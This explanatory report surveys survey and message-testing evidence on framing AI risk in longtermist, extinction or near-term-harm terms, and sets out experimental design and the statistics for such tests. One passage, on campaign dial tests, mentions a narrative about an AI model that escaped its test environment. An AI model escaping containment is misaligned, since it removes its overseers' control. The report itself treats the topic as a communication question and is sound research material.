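# Survey and message-testing evidence on longtermist, extinction and near-term-harm framings of AI risk

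## Three ways to argue that AI risk matters, and why people began testing them

People who want governments and companies to do more about AI risk disagree about how to make the case. Some appeal to the interests of future generations, some to the chance that AI kills everyone now alive, and others to the harm AI is already doing. Since 2022, researchers have tested which of these appeals the public likes, which raise concern, and which lead people to back regulation or act themselves. These studies, called message tests, compare how people respond to different wordings or arguments. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and funders, has done much of this work, and university groups and campaign organisations have done most of the rest.

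Researchers call the choice of appeal a framing. A longtermist framing justifies action by appealing to the interests of future generations. A short message might read, "The way we build AI now could shape how people live thousands of years from today, and they have no say in it."

In an extinction framing, the reason to act is that AI might kill everyone or permanently disempower humanity. The best-known example is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence published in May 2023. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 researchers, executives and other professionals signed it, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

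A near-term-harm framing is about harms happening now or expected soon, such as job loss, bias, misinformation or harm to children. Two weeks before the extinction statement, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, used this framing when they wrote, "These risks are real and here now, not in a science fiction future."

The labels can mislead newcomers because "near-term" describes the kind of harm as well as its date, and many people who fear extinction expect it soon. Shammas (2026), in *Parents confront a new fear*, described a mother who stopped in the street on the way home from her children's school after reading AI insiders' warnings of human extinction. She feared for her own children, so the warnings affected her without any argument about distant generations. Messages about grandchildren are harder to classify because they can express either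 a worry about survival or a duty to future generations.

### Longtermism, existential risk and extinction

William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others), distinguished weak from strong longtermism in a reply to Scott Alexander's *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022). Weak longtermism holds that protecting the interests of future generations is *a* key moral priority of our time, which leaves room for others of the same rank. Strong longtermism holds that it is *the* key moral priority. MacAskill preferred to promote the weak version because he was more confident in it and thought the two recommend the same actions most of the time. A survey respondent could easily accept one and reject the other, so a finding that people dislike "longtermism" is hard to interpret unless the researcher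 reports which version respondents read.

Existential risk includes more than extinction. The standard definition, which appears in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, covers any outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently or drastically curtail its potential". A worldwide dictatorship that used AI to make itself permanent would count, even if nobody died. Global catastrophic risk means a risk of very great worldwide harm, whether or not humanity would recover. A pandemic that killed half the world's population would be a global catastrophe, but it would be an existential one only if civilisation never recovered.

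Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found that both critics and proponents use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as if they were synonyms. Swoboda and colleagues proposed reserving "existential risk" mainly for extinction, since most of the public argument is about that. This would simplify the debate, but the term would no longer cover permanent dictatorship and permanent collapse.

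How much the distinction matters depends on whose interests count. Someone who cares only about people now alive may think a rise in the death toll from 99% to 100% of humanity is no worse than a rise from 80% to 81%. A longtermist would consider the last percentage point by far the worst, because it also prevents all future generations from existing.

### The 2022 dispute over introductions

In April 2022 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and widely read blogger, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that people who talk to non-philosophers about AI should begin with existential risk and leave out longtermism. Effective altruists were then putting "long-term" into the names of funds and preparing for MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Alexander thought this was a poor way to open the conversation. "If you're under ~50, unaligned AI might kill you and everyone you know", Alexander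 wrote, "unaligned" meaning that the system pursues goals its makers did not intend. A speaker who starts there does not first have to persuade listeners that a person born in the year 30,000 matters as much as they do, and is less open to the charge of neglecting people who suffer today. Objections will then be about whether the danger is real, which is the question worth arguing about.

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, had made much the same case two months earlier in *Simplify EA pitches to “holy shit, x-risk”* (2022). He argued that two claims are enough to justify most of effective altruism's practical conclusions: that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within his lifetime, and that engineered or natural pandemics have at least a 0.1% chance. He reasoned that each further premise in an introduction is another place to lose the listener, and that premises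 about the moral standing of future people are contentious.

Both arguments depend on the two outlooks agreeing about what to do. Alexander constructed an artificial case in which they disagree. Suppose a donor can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain, or have a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, the first option is worth 100 million deaths averted (a billion times one tenth), and so is the second (ten billion times one hundredth). Someone who counts only the living would be indifferent, but a longtermist would choose to try to prevent the war because of all the people who would otherwise never exist. Alexander argued that real choices almost never look like this. *Longtermist causes is a tricky classification* (2023) lends this some support by describing many people in AI safety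 and pandemic preparedness who are not strongly motivated by the long-term future.

Other participants in the thread objected that leaving out future generations removes a philosophical premise but makes the argument depend more on the empirical premise that the probability of extinction is high. One of them, who taught introductory courses, converted probabilities into average deaths per year. A 10% chance of extinction within a century comes to about 7 million deaths a year, far more than malaria causes. A 0.1% chance comes to about 70,000, and the participant did not think that justified as many resources as more likely problems. For a longtermist, even a 0.1% chance is overwhelmingly important. The better introduction therefore depends partly on which premise an audience finds harder to accept, and people who had talked to many newcomers disagreed about that too.

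MacAskill replied later in the year that it was not obvious which idea resonates better, and that advocates are badly placed to guess. Listeners to two similar podcasts can respond to different messages, and small changes in wording can matter. "We care about future generations" and "We care about the unborn" are close in meaning but would get very different reactions in American politics. Experts also find it hard to imagine hearing their own ideas for the first time. MacAskill added that many people hate the idea of AI risk, seeing it as a preoccupation of technology enthusiasts or a doomsday cult. He cited earlier Rethink Priorities tests as a sign that longtermism and existential risk were about equally well received.

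In the other half of the reply, MacAskill said advocates should promote the goals they fundamentally believe in, not just a convenient means to them, because means go out of date. If campaigners tell people to eat less meat for their health, for example, some may switch from beef to chicken, which is worse for animals. Similarly, people who care about AI only because they fear dying might lose interest if progress slowed, or decide that the benefits to themselves outweigh a small risk and push for faster development. And even if humanity avoided extinction, people could still use AI to lock in bad values, a danger that an extinction message leaves out. MacAskill advised promoting both ideas and seeing how each caught on.

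Alexander had also made a claim about how listeners respond, and MacAskill had answered it with survey results. That part of their disagreement is factual, so surveys can help answer it, but they cannot settle whether advocates ought to lead with their deepest beliefs.

### The critics who object to talk of extinction

Alexander and MacAskill both wanted more attention for catastrophic risk, but a third camp thinks such attention does damage. This camp became prominent in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, by researchers who had written an influential critique of large language models, replied that the harms are "real and present" and that regulators should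 focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* reported at the time that some critics went further and attacked longtermism itself, linking it to eugenics. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the result as an emerging conflict of identity between people worried about existing social impacts and people worried about future systems.

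The extinction statement drew similar replies. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the next day, questions why extinction should be singled out when AI poses other serious risks to society, and argues that signatories who thought current systems could wipe out humanity should be shutting down their data centres. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made the fullest case for starting from present harms in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2024). They listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by management software, and accused corporate labs of steering regulators towards imaginary scenarios.

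Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed this "distraction argument" step by step. According to the argument, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, allows companies to turn public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that do not yet exist. These effects are said to distract from harms that AI causes today. The philosophers found little support for the premises. They argued that the release of ChatGPT explains the surge of investment more simply, and that both California's legislature and the Biden administration acted on deepfakes, fraud and bias while talk of extinction was at its height. They conceded that some trade-offs are likely. One co-author works at the Future of Life Institute, which is a party to the dispute. The paper's evidence concerns laws, money and search trends. It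 does not show how reading an article about extinction affects a person's concern about bias or job loss, which is the part of the argument that an experiment can test.

Some writers take milder positions. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, asked why people should not care about both kinds of risk, and argued that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it needs to be to deserve attention. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) recommends that policymakers spend most of their effort on more urgent risks without dismissing the existential one.

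The dispute was as sharp as ever in autumn 2026. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, argued that constant focus on the end of the world has made AI's real harms worse, and Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, called extinction a story imposed by the AI industry. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, suggested that the warnings also advertise the technology's power. These claims concern motives and politics as well as attention. A study showing that people respond strongly to messages about present harms would not test them, because such messages can work well whether or not extinction messages distract people.

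### From argument to experiment

Rethink Priorities sought funding to test the framings because the debate so far had rested on "a priori speculation", as it put it in a proposal on the funding site Manifund titled *Experiments to test EA longtermist framings and branding*. When it published its first three pilot studies in November 2024, it also reported how well people had predicted the results. It had opened six questions on Manifold, a site where users bet on future events, and the betting favoured the wrong answer in four of them. Bettors gave their favoured answers probabilities between 60% and 72%, so about four of the six should have been right if those probabilities were well judged. This is a reason to distrust confident guesses about what will persuade people, but it doesn't measure how bad such guesses are, because there were only six questions and Rethink Priorities had chosen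 only comparisons it already knew to be statistically significant.

The basic way to do better is to assign messages at random. With enough people, the groups will be similar on average in age, politics and prior worry about AI, so a difference in their answers can be attributed to the messages, within sampling error. In one of the 2024 pilots, about 1,400 American adults rated brief descriptions of eight causes. Each person saw one of two descriptions of each cause, chosen at random, so roughly 700 people read each description. Only one of the two descriptions of AI risk included the word "extinction".

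Comparing two messages shows which does better, but not whether either has any effect. To measure that, a researcher needs a control group that sees no message or one about an unrelated subject.

In a between-subjects design, each person sees one version and the researcher compares groups, while in a within-subjects design each person rates several versions. The pilot just described used both. It compared the two AI descriptions between subjects, but its comparison of AI with climate change was largely within-subjects, because everyone rated both causes. Within-subjects designs need fewer respondents, since each one supplies several ratings and serves as their own point of comparison. But as Rethink Priorities acknowledged, people who rate several items tend to rate them against one another. Because people outside a survey would usually meet only one of the messages, a between-subjects design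 is the better guide to how they would respond to it.

A before-and-after study asks the same people the same question before and after a message, usually with no comparison group. Suppose support for a law rises from 40% to 50%. The message may have caused the increase. Respondents may also have given the answer they thought the researcher wanted, which is called a demand effect. Or answering the question once may have made them think harder the second time. If support in a randomly assigned control group rose from 40% to 46% over the same interval, we would attribute about 4 of the 10 points to the message.

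Preregistration guards against selective reporting. Before collecting data, researchers publish their hypotheses, main outcomes, sample size and planned analysis. A study of three framings and four outcomes allows twelve pairwise comparisons. If the framings did not differ in their effects and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% significance test is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. Researchers who chose which comparison to report after seeing the results could therefore report a false positive nearly half the time. A preregistered plan lets readers see which comparison the researchers intended to make.

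### Four outcomes

The studies measure four main things, the simplest of which is liking. Rethink Priorities used a seven-point scale from "Dislike a great deal" to "Like a great deal", but what people rated differed between pilots. In one pilot they rated a movement that promotes giving resources to a cause, and in another they rated terms such as "longtermism" on their own.

Concern is how worried people are about AI or a particular harm from it. An unpleasant message can score low on liking and still raise concern. Support for regulation is agreement that government should act, either in general or through a specific law. A pilot by Noah Wilson asked participants about both after they had spent an average of three minutes with educational material on catastrophic risks from AI. Afterward, 79% said they had become more concerned, and 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation.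 Wilson took this as evidence that brief interventions work. But the figures are people's own reports of how much they had changed, which are especially open to demand effects, and on their own they don't show what a control group would have said.

The last outcome is willingness to act, for instance by joining a mailing list, giving money, contacting a legislator or changing careers. Most studies measure this by what people say they would do, and a few record whether they do it.

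## Setting up a fair comparison between framings

Random assignment lets a researcher attribute a difference in any of these outcomes to the messages, but it does not show which feature of the messages caused it. Real messages about AI usually differ in many ways. An extinction message describes a worse outcome than a message about job losses, and one that many readers find less familiar and less likely. It may also end with a different demand, such as a treaty instead of retraining for workers.

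*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) compares themes ranging from jobs and children to existential risk. If a message about jobs does better, the reason may be that people care more about jobs, or that they find job losses easier to picture or more probable. Campaigners sometimes combine framings on purpose. In *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, the consultancy Engagious (2026) recommended a narrative that starts with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moves on to an AI model that escaped its test environment, and ends with catastrophe. That may be good advice for a speech, but a test of the whole narrative cannot show whether the ending helped.

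### Changing only the reason for caring

To isolate the framing, a tester can write one message and change only the part that gives the reason. Suppose every version opens with "Companies are building AI systems that they do not know how to control" and closes with "Congress should require independent safety tests before companies release new systems." The middle varies:

| Version | Middle of the message |
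|---|---|
| No reason | (nothing) |
| Jobs | Within ten years, AI could cause mass unemployment. Ten million people would lose their jobs. |
| Mass death | Within ten years, AI could cause mass death. Ten million people would lose their lives. |
| Extinction | Within ten years, AI could cause human extinction. Everyone alive today would lose their life. |
| Future generations | Within ten years, AI could cause human extinction. Future generations would never get to live. |

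All four reasons are fifteen words long and share a date, a level of certainty and a remedy. Each comparison then has a definite meaning:

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Any reason and No reason | Whether that reason adds anything to the bare demand for safety tests |
| Jobs and Mass death | The effect of the kind of harm, with the number of victims fixed |
| Mass death and Extinction | The effect of raising the death toll from ten million to everyone |
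| Extinction and Future generations | The effect of stressing the loss to future people instead of the living |
| Jobs and Extinction | The combined effect of the kind of harm and its scale |
| Mass death and Future generations | The combined effect of scale and whose loss the message stresses |
| Jobs and Future generations | The combined effect of all three changes |

The comparison between Extinction and Future generations is the most relevant to the dispute between Alexander and MacAskill. But it tests only a change of emphasis, because readers of the Future generations version will realise that they would die too. Testing concern for future people alone would require another version, in which AI spares everyone now alive but makes life worse for people born a century from now.

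Many near-term-harm messages, if they persuade people, do so because the harm has already begun. An honest extinction message can't include that claim, so matching the messages means leaving it out. A tester who wants to measure the advantage of present harms can add a version that reads "AI is already costing people their jobs" and compare it with the Jobs version.

Even matched wording can leave readers with different beliefs about things the text never mentions. In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018), 3,080 Americans read about a country developing nuclear weapons, described as either a democracy or not a democracy. Readers of the democracy version were more likely to picture a rich, mostly white and Christian country allied with the United States. Any of those beliefs could have changed their support for attacking the country. Similarly, the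 word "extinction" might make a reader think that the danger is remote or that the writer is an extremist.

Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the test. A campaign that wants to know which message works should count such inferences as part of the effect, since readers outside the survey will make them too, but they are a source of error for a researcher who wants to know whether people care about future generations. Dafoe and colleagues recommended checking for them with placebo questions, which ask about something the change in wording should not affect. Here the tester could ask respondents how likely human extinction is within ten years. If readers of the Extinction and Future generations versions give different answers, the versions differ in more than whose loss they stress.

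The usual remedy is to state the missing details. In the nuclear experiment, this narrowed differences in beliefs about the specified details but seldom eliminated them, and it had little effect on beliefs about other details. Asking readers to consider the situation in the abstract did not help. Extra details can also make a message implausible, and the same detail can affect two framings differently. A 5% chance of human extinction sounds alarming, but a 5% chance of large job losses may sound reassuring to someone who already expects such losses.

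### Several messages for each framing

If the Jobs version beats the Extinction version, the tester has learned only that one paragraph about jobs did better than one paragraph about extinction, not that one framing does better than the other. Wells and Windschitl (1999) argued in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* that such an experiment effectively has a sample size of one, however many people take part.

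Their best example concerns child witnesses. Some studies had found that mock jurors believed children less than adults, and others had found the reverse, but most had used only one child and one adult. When Wells and two colleagues showed jurors 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, witnesses of the same age differed far more from one another than the age groups did, so the earlier studies had in effect compared individual witnesses rather than age groups.

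Researchers easily miss this problem. Wells and Windschitl described a flawed study to psychology faculty. It tested whether passers-by give directions more readily to men than to women, but used only one man and one woman. Fewer than 15% of the faculty noticed the flaw when the description said "the male accomplice" and "the female accomplice", but 63% did when it called them Frank Miller and Judy Tendore. Readers of AI message tests can check for the same flaw by replacing "the extinction framing" with "this paragraph about extinction" and seeing whether the conclusion still sounds justified.

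Testing a single pair of messages can badly mislead, as an invented example shows. A tester writes an extinction message and a near-term-harm message in each of four formats. The numbers are the average levels of concern, on a seven-point scale, that the tester would find with unlimited respondents.

| Format | Extinction | Near-term harm |
|---|---|---|
| News report | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Expert's warning | 4.2 | 4.4 |
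| Open letter | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Parent's story | 4.8 | 5.0 |

The near-term-harm message scores 0.2 points higher than the extinction message in every format. But if a tester picks one message from each column at random, the extinction message scores higher in six of the 16 possible pairs. In three of those six, it leads by at least 0.4 points, which would almost certainly be statistically significant with 700 readers per message. In the other three, it leads by only 0.1 points, which usually wouldn't be significant with 700 readers per message but nearly always would be with 7,000. Adding readers therefore makes a statistically significant result in the wrong direction more likely. Wells and Windschitl called this kind of result diametrical error.

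Two messages per framing are better than one, but not by much. If the framings are equally good on average, there is still a one in three chance that both messages from one framing will beat both from the other. The chance falls to one in ten with three messages each and to about 3% with four.

Real messages vary at least as much as those in the example. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed 1,149 studies of 30 message design choices, such as whether to tell a story or use humour. For each choice they calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the result of the next similar study will probably fall. For 28 of the 30 choices, the interval included effects in both directions. Messages that depicted a more severe threat, for example, were more persuasive on average across 55 studies, but the prediction interval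 ran from a correlation of −0.11 to one of 0.33. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, that is roughly from 0.3 points worse to 1 point better. Two studies can therefore find opposite effects of a frightening message without contradicting each other.

Blumenau and Lauderdale (2021), in *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric*, built this variation into their design. They wrote 336 arguments, using 14 types of rhetoric on both sides of 12 British political issues, and asked 3,317 people which of two arguments was more persuasive, though people may not be able to judge this accurately. Appeals to authority did best on average and personal attacks worst, but persuasiveness varied much more among arguments of the same type than between the type averages. Comparisons with other countries were among both the strongest and the weakest arguments. Each argument appeared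 in only about 79 pairings, too few to judge it reliably alone. A multilevel model made these small samples useful by estimating the average for each type and the spread around it together. Longer arguments also did somewhat better, which is a good reason to match length.

Methodologists disagree about how to choose the messages. Jackson and Jacobs argued in 1983 that researchers should use several messages per category and treat differences among them as random variation, like differences among people (described in Brashers and Jackson, 1999, *Changing Conceptions of "Message Effects"*). On this view more messages are better, because the aim is to generalise to untested messages. Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, argued that the main aim should be to rule out rival explanations, for which five to ten well-chosen pairs can be enough. He also recommended plotting the result for every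 pair. In one psychology study he reanalysed, people were on average more willing to reveal a secret misdeed if it was intentional, but only 11 of 20 scenarios showed a significant effect. The largest effect came from a scenario about a man who cut himself deliberately, whom respondents may have wanted to help rather than punish.

Matched pairs largely meet both demands for AI framings. In the table above, comparing messages within a format removes the differences between formats, and every pair yields the right answer. Real pairs will agree less closely, and plotting the result for each pair would show whether one striking extinction story had produced the whole average.

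The tester also needs a source of messages. For FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), researchers listed what a frame had to accomplish, brainstormed candidates, and revised them after comments from experts and project partners. Blumenau and Lauderdale adapted many of their arguments from parliamentary debates, and found that the ones they wrote themselves did about as well. A tester who favours one framing may still write its messages with more care, so it is safer for each writer to produce matched messages for every framing. Picking the most promising example of each framing by eye is unreliable. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, analysed 617 advertisements that American campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people, and found it difficult to predict which would persuade.

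### How many people and how many messages

In the Rethink Priorities pilot described earlier, about 700 people read each description of AI risk. Suppose individual answers on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, a plausible figure for attitude questions. The standard error of the difference between two groups, which measures how much the result would vary from sample to sample by chance, is

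1.5 × √(1/700 + 1/700) ≈ 0.08 points.

A difference passes the usual 5% significance test if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. With a standard error of 0.08 points, that is about 0.16 points. But if the true difference were exactly 0.16, half of all such studies would miss that threshold. For a study to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference (80% power), the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. The smallest difference the study can reliably detect is therefore about 0.22 points, equivalent to moving 22 readers in every hundred up the scale by one point. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many people.

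The median effect in O'Keefe and Hoeken's review was a correlation of about 0.10, or roughly 0.3 points on this scale. They calculated that detecting it with 80% power takes 780 people in total, but the median study had 161. With about 80 people per version, a study has a one in four chance of detecting such an effect, and a difference must reach about 0.46 points to be significant. So when a study this small finds a significant effect in the right direction, it overstates the effect's size by at least half.

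These calculations apply to two particular texts. To draw a conclusion about framings, the tester must also allow for variation between messages. For matched pairs the standard error becomes

√(2σ²/N + δ²/m),

where σ is the standard deviation of individual answers, N the number of readers per framing, δ the standard deviation of the true gap from pair to pair, and m the number of pairs. Suppose δ is 0.2. With one pair and 700 readers per framing, the standard error is about 0.22 points, and even a million readers would not bring it below 0.20. With ten pairs and only 70 readers per text, it falls to about 0.10. Spreading the same 1,400 people over twenty texts is therefore much better than giving them two. Nobody has to read all twenty, either. *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* (2022) reports that a study can keep adequate power when each person sees only some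 of the material.

Asking the outcome question before the message as well as after it also improves precision. If the two answers correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first removes about half the variance (0.7² = 0.49), so 700 people give nearly the precision of 1,400. But people may stick to their first answer or guess the purpose of the study. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* warns that an influential finding in favour of this approach is based on six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly experienced survey-takers.

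Claims about subgroups need far more people. In its Manifund proposal, Rethink Priorities planned to compare responses by age, gender and race and among students. In a simpler case, where half of the 1,400 respondents are Democrats and half are Republicans, only 350 people in each party read each text, so the smallest detectable difference rises to 0.32 points. Campaigners usually want to know whether a framing works better on one party than on the other. That requires comparing two differences, each with its own error, which raises the smallest detectable gap to about 0.45 points. Detecting a gap of 0.22 points would take 5,600 people, and a gap of 0.11 about 22,000.

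Researchers often report that a message worked on Democrats but not on Republicans because only the Democratic result was significant, without testing whether the two effects differ. Suppose the effect is 0.30 points among Democrats and 0.15 among Republicans. With 350 people per text in each party, only the Democratic effect is significant. But the difference between the two effects is 0.15 with a standard error of 0.16, which doesn't show that the message affected the parties differently.

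### Fixing outcomes and hypotheses in advance

The outcome question can favour one framing. If it asks how worried people are about human extinction, the extinction message has an advantage, because it has just put that idea in readers' minds. A general question about regulation is fairer. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes one, in which people rate from 1 to 7 how much they agree or disagree that AI requires regulation. But if most people already choose 6 or 7, no message can raise the average much. A question about a particular law leaves more room for the average to rise, but the answers will also depend on the details of that law. Testers must also decide when to ask, since an effect measured straight after reading may fade.

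A useful hypothesis names the versions, the outcome, the direction and the smallest difference that would matter. One example is "Readers of the Future generations messages will score at least 0.2 points lower than readers of the Extinction messages on agreement that AI requires regulation." The plan should also state which respondents to exclude and which subgroups to compare. Researchers can still explore the data afterwards if they label those findings as exploratory.

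Testing more outcomes makes a false positive more likely. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) covers five groups of questions, including responsibility for harm, loss of control and the replacement of workers. If wording had no effect, one independent test per group at the 5% significance level would still produce at least one false positive 23% of the time.

Corrections for multiple comparisons differ in strictness. Suppose the four smallest p-values among twelve comparisons are 0.001, 0.0044, 0.012 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.1. Without correction, four results are significant at the 0.05 level.

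- The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests. The threshold is 0.0042, and only the result at 0.001 survives.
- Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Two results survive. It gives the same protection as Bonferroni against even one false positive and loses less power, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except simplicity.
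- The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the expected share of false positives among the results that a researcher reports as significant. It finds the largest p-value that is no greater than its rank, divided by twelve, times 0.05, and accepts that result and every smaller one. Three results survive. It suits a study that screens many messages for a later test, where one false lead does little harm.

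Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces statistical power. At the Bonferroni threshold, the smallest difference detectable with 700 people per version rises from 0.22 to about 0.30 points, and detecting a 0.22-point difference would take about 1,225 people per version. Naming one main outcome and a few comparisons in advance, or averaging several related questions into one score, requires fewer people.

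The smallest difference that matters also determines what a tester can conclude from a null result. Rethink Priorities noted in its proposal that finding no difference between framings would be useful because it could end much unfruitful speculation, but the study has to be large enough to rule out differences that matter. Suppose two texts differ by 0.02 points in a test. With 700 readers each, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.14 to 0.18, so a tester who had set 0.2 as the smallest difference that matters can conclude that the texts do about equally well. With 80 readers each, the interval runs from −0.44 to 0.48, so either text could still have a sizeable advantage.

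## Testing whether people like the words and the ideas

MacAskill told Alexander that longtermism and existential risk were about equally well received, based partly on an unpublished message test by Rethink Priorities. In the thread under *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, he described the three messages that did best. One used the Covid-19 pandemic as a reason to prepare for other risks "which could threaten humanity's long-term future". Another said that each threat might be unlikely in any given year, but that the odds of readers' children or grandchildren facing one were "uncomfortably high". The third called for a good future for our grandchildren and their grandchildren.

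Another participant replied that the pandemic message and the message about odds stress risk much more than the long term, and suspected that the remaining message owed much of its appeal to the phrase "ensure a good future". On this reading, the messages that did best were about risk. The reply is persuasive about the message on odds, because a parent could accept it without caring about anyone born centuries from now. But the message about descendants is a longtermist framing, though a mild one, since it looks only about a century ahead and speaks of the reader's own family.

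The ranking is hard to interpret without the scores, the sample size or the losing messages. When testers compare many messages, part of the winners' lead is usually due to luck.

MacAskill also reported that the terms "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did a fair amount better than "existential risk". This doesn't clearly support either side of the dispute, since only one of the two better terms refers to the long term. The test included no message about AI. Rethink Priorities did ask how much the government should prepare for each of about ten risks, and AI came last, but MacAskill thought this revealed little. The survey also took place before ChatGPT's release, when most people had given AI risk little thought.

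### Describing AI risk with and without extinction

The three pilots that Rethink Priorities published in November 2024 are much easier to judge, because it released the wording and sample sizes. In the simplest, about 1,400 American adults rated eight causes, each described in either moderate or more controversial terms. The moderate description of AI risk was "Ensuring that advanced artificial intelligence is safe, through research and regulation." The more controversial one referred to working to prevent possible threats from advanced AI, "which could threaten the extinction of humanity".

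People generally liked the controversial descriptions less, but the size of the gap varied widely. It was large for factory farming, where the controversial version proposed ending the practice and campaigning against eating animal products, and for digital sentience, the idea that AI systems may be conscious and have interests of their own. For climate change and pandemic preparedness, people seemed to like both versions equally. Rethink Priorities put AI risk in neither group, so mentioning extinction seems to have made people like the description somewhat less, but by a smaller amount than calling for an end to factory farming did.

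The pandemic result shows that Americans don't dislike every cause that mentions the end of humanity. The controversial version warned of diseases that "could threaten the destruction of humanity", yet it did as well as a version about strengthening health systems. Rethink Priorities suggested that Covid-19 had made such warnings about disease sound less alarmist, though it acknowledged that its two descriptions might have been too similar. If familiarity is the explanation, the AI result could soon be out of date.

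The two AI descriptions also differ in more than the mention of extinction. Only the moderate one offers a remedy, so it may have done better because people like regulation. Rethink Priorities said it would need to test more framings to find out whether people were reacting to "extinction" or to something else.

The pilot was also too small to detect modest gaps. Rethink Priorities weighted the answers so that the sample matched American adults on age, education, income, party and other characteristics. Weighting makes an average more representative but usually less precise. If half the respondents counted as 1.5 people each and the other half as 0.5, 700 respondents would give only the precision of 560 equally weighted ones, and the smallest reliably detectable gap would rise from about 0.22 points to 0.25. The pandemic descriptions appeared to tie, but they could differ by that much.

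Democrats liked all eight causes more than Republicans did, especially climate change. Women liked them about as much as men did, or slightly more, except for the controversial description of digital sentience.

### Separating the name from the idea

People may dislike the word "longtermism" but like the idea, in which case advocates need only a better name. To test this, Rethink Priorities randomly assigned about 2,100 American adults to three groups. It showed the first group, of 690 people, only names, such as "effective altruism" and "existential risk reduction", and told them to judge the names alone and not to look anything up. The second group, of 696, saw descriptions without the names, and the third, of 710, saw both.

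One of the nine items, "positive action", was a deliberately vague phrase about making the world a better place, which few people would object to. It served as a rough benchmark for the others.

Most names scored lower on their own than their descriptions did, mainly because more people gave a neutral answer, as one would expect if they did not know what the names meant. The exceptions were "positive action", "effective giving" and "high impact giving", which are easier to understand or may just sound pleasant. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" came just behind the two giving names. "Existential security", meaning a future in which threats to humanity's survival are very small and remain so, did relatively badly, and "longtermism" did particularly badly.

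Descriptions raised the scores of nearly all the unclear names except longtermism, which did poorly in all three groups. When Rethink Priorities asked people to pick their most and least preferred items, more people picked longtermism as their least preferred than any other item, and fewer picked it as their most preferred. A new name alone would therefore probably not make this version of the idea popular.

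Rethink Priorities gave respondents the weak version of longtermism, describing it as the view that having a good influence on the future, perhaps hundreds or thousands of years from now, is "a key moral priority of our time." So objections to strong longtermism can't explain why longtermism did poorly.

The pilot also tested two names, "global catastrophic risk reduction" and "existential risk reduction", with the same description. In the group that saw both names and descriptions, each person saw this description under one of the two names, chosen at random, so any difference in ratings beyond chance must come from the name. In its conclusions, Rethink Priorities singled out only "global catastrophic risk reduction" as relatively well liked. This fits the unpublished 2022 result, but it is weaker evidence than an estimate of the difference between the two names' ratings.

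People who saw descriptions rated only five items, while people who saw names alone rated all nine. Rethink Priorities did this to avoid tiring respondents and to keep very similar items apart. The groups therefore differed in which other items they could compare each one with, as well as in how much they knew about it. This could have shifted scores slightly, but it's hard to see why it would have held down longtermism's score alone.

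### Longtermism against named causes

In the British pilot, about 1,200 adults rated seven items on the same seven-point scale, each with a name and a description. Rethink Priorities wanted to know whether people prefer specific causes, such as AI safety, to broad ideas, such as effective altruism. It set out the exact wording in a question for bettors, *Would UK respondents like “effective altruism” or “Global catastrophic risk reduction” more?*

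The table shows four of the items, with shortened descriptions.

| Item | Description | Mean rating | Probability of superiority of AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Making advanced AI safe through research and regulation | 6.00 | – |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | A field that seeks to reduce threats to civilisation, such as pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids | 5.95 | 51% |
| Effective giving | A movement for using evidence to decide where to donate | 5.65 | 61% |
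| Longtermism | The view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority | 4.75 | 78% |

People liked pandemic preparedness about as much as AI safety. They liked effective altruism and climate change action about as much as effective giving. They also liked the broad idea of reducing catastrophic risk as much as reducing specific risks, so the results do not show a general preference for specific causes.

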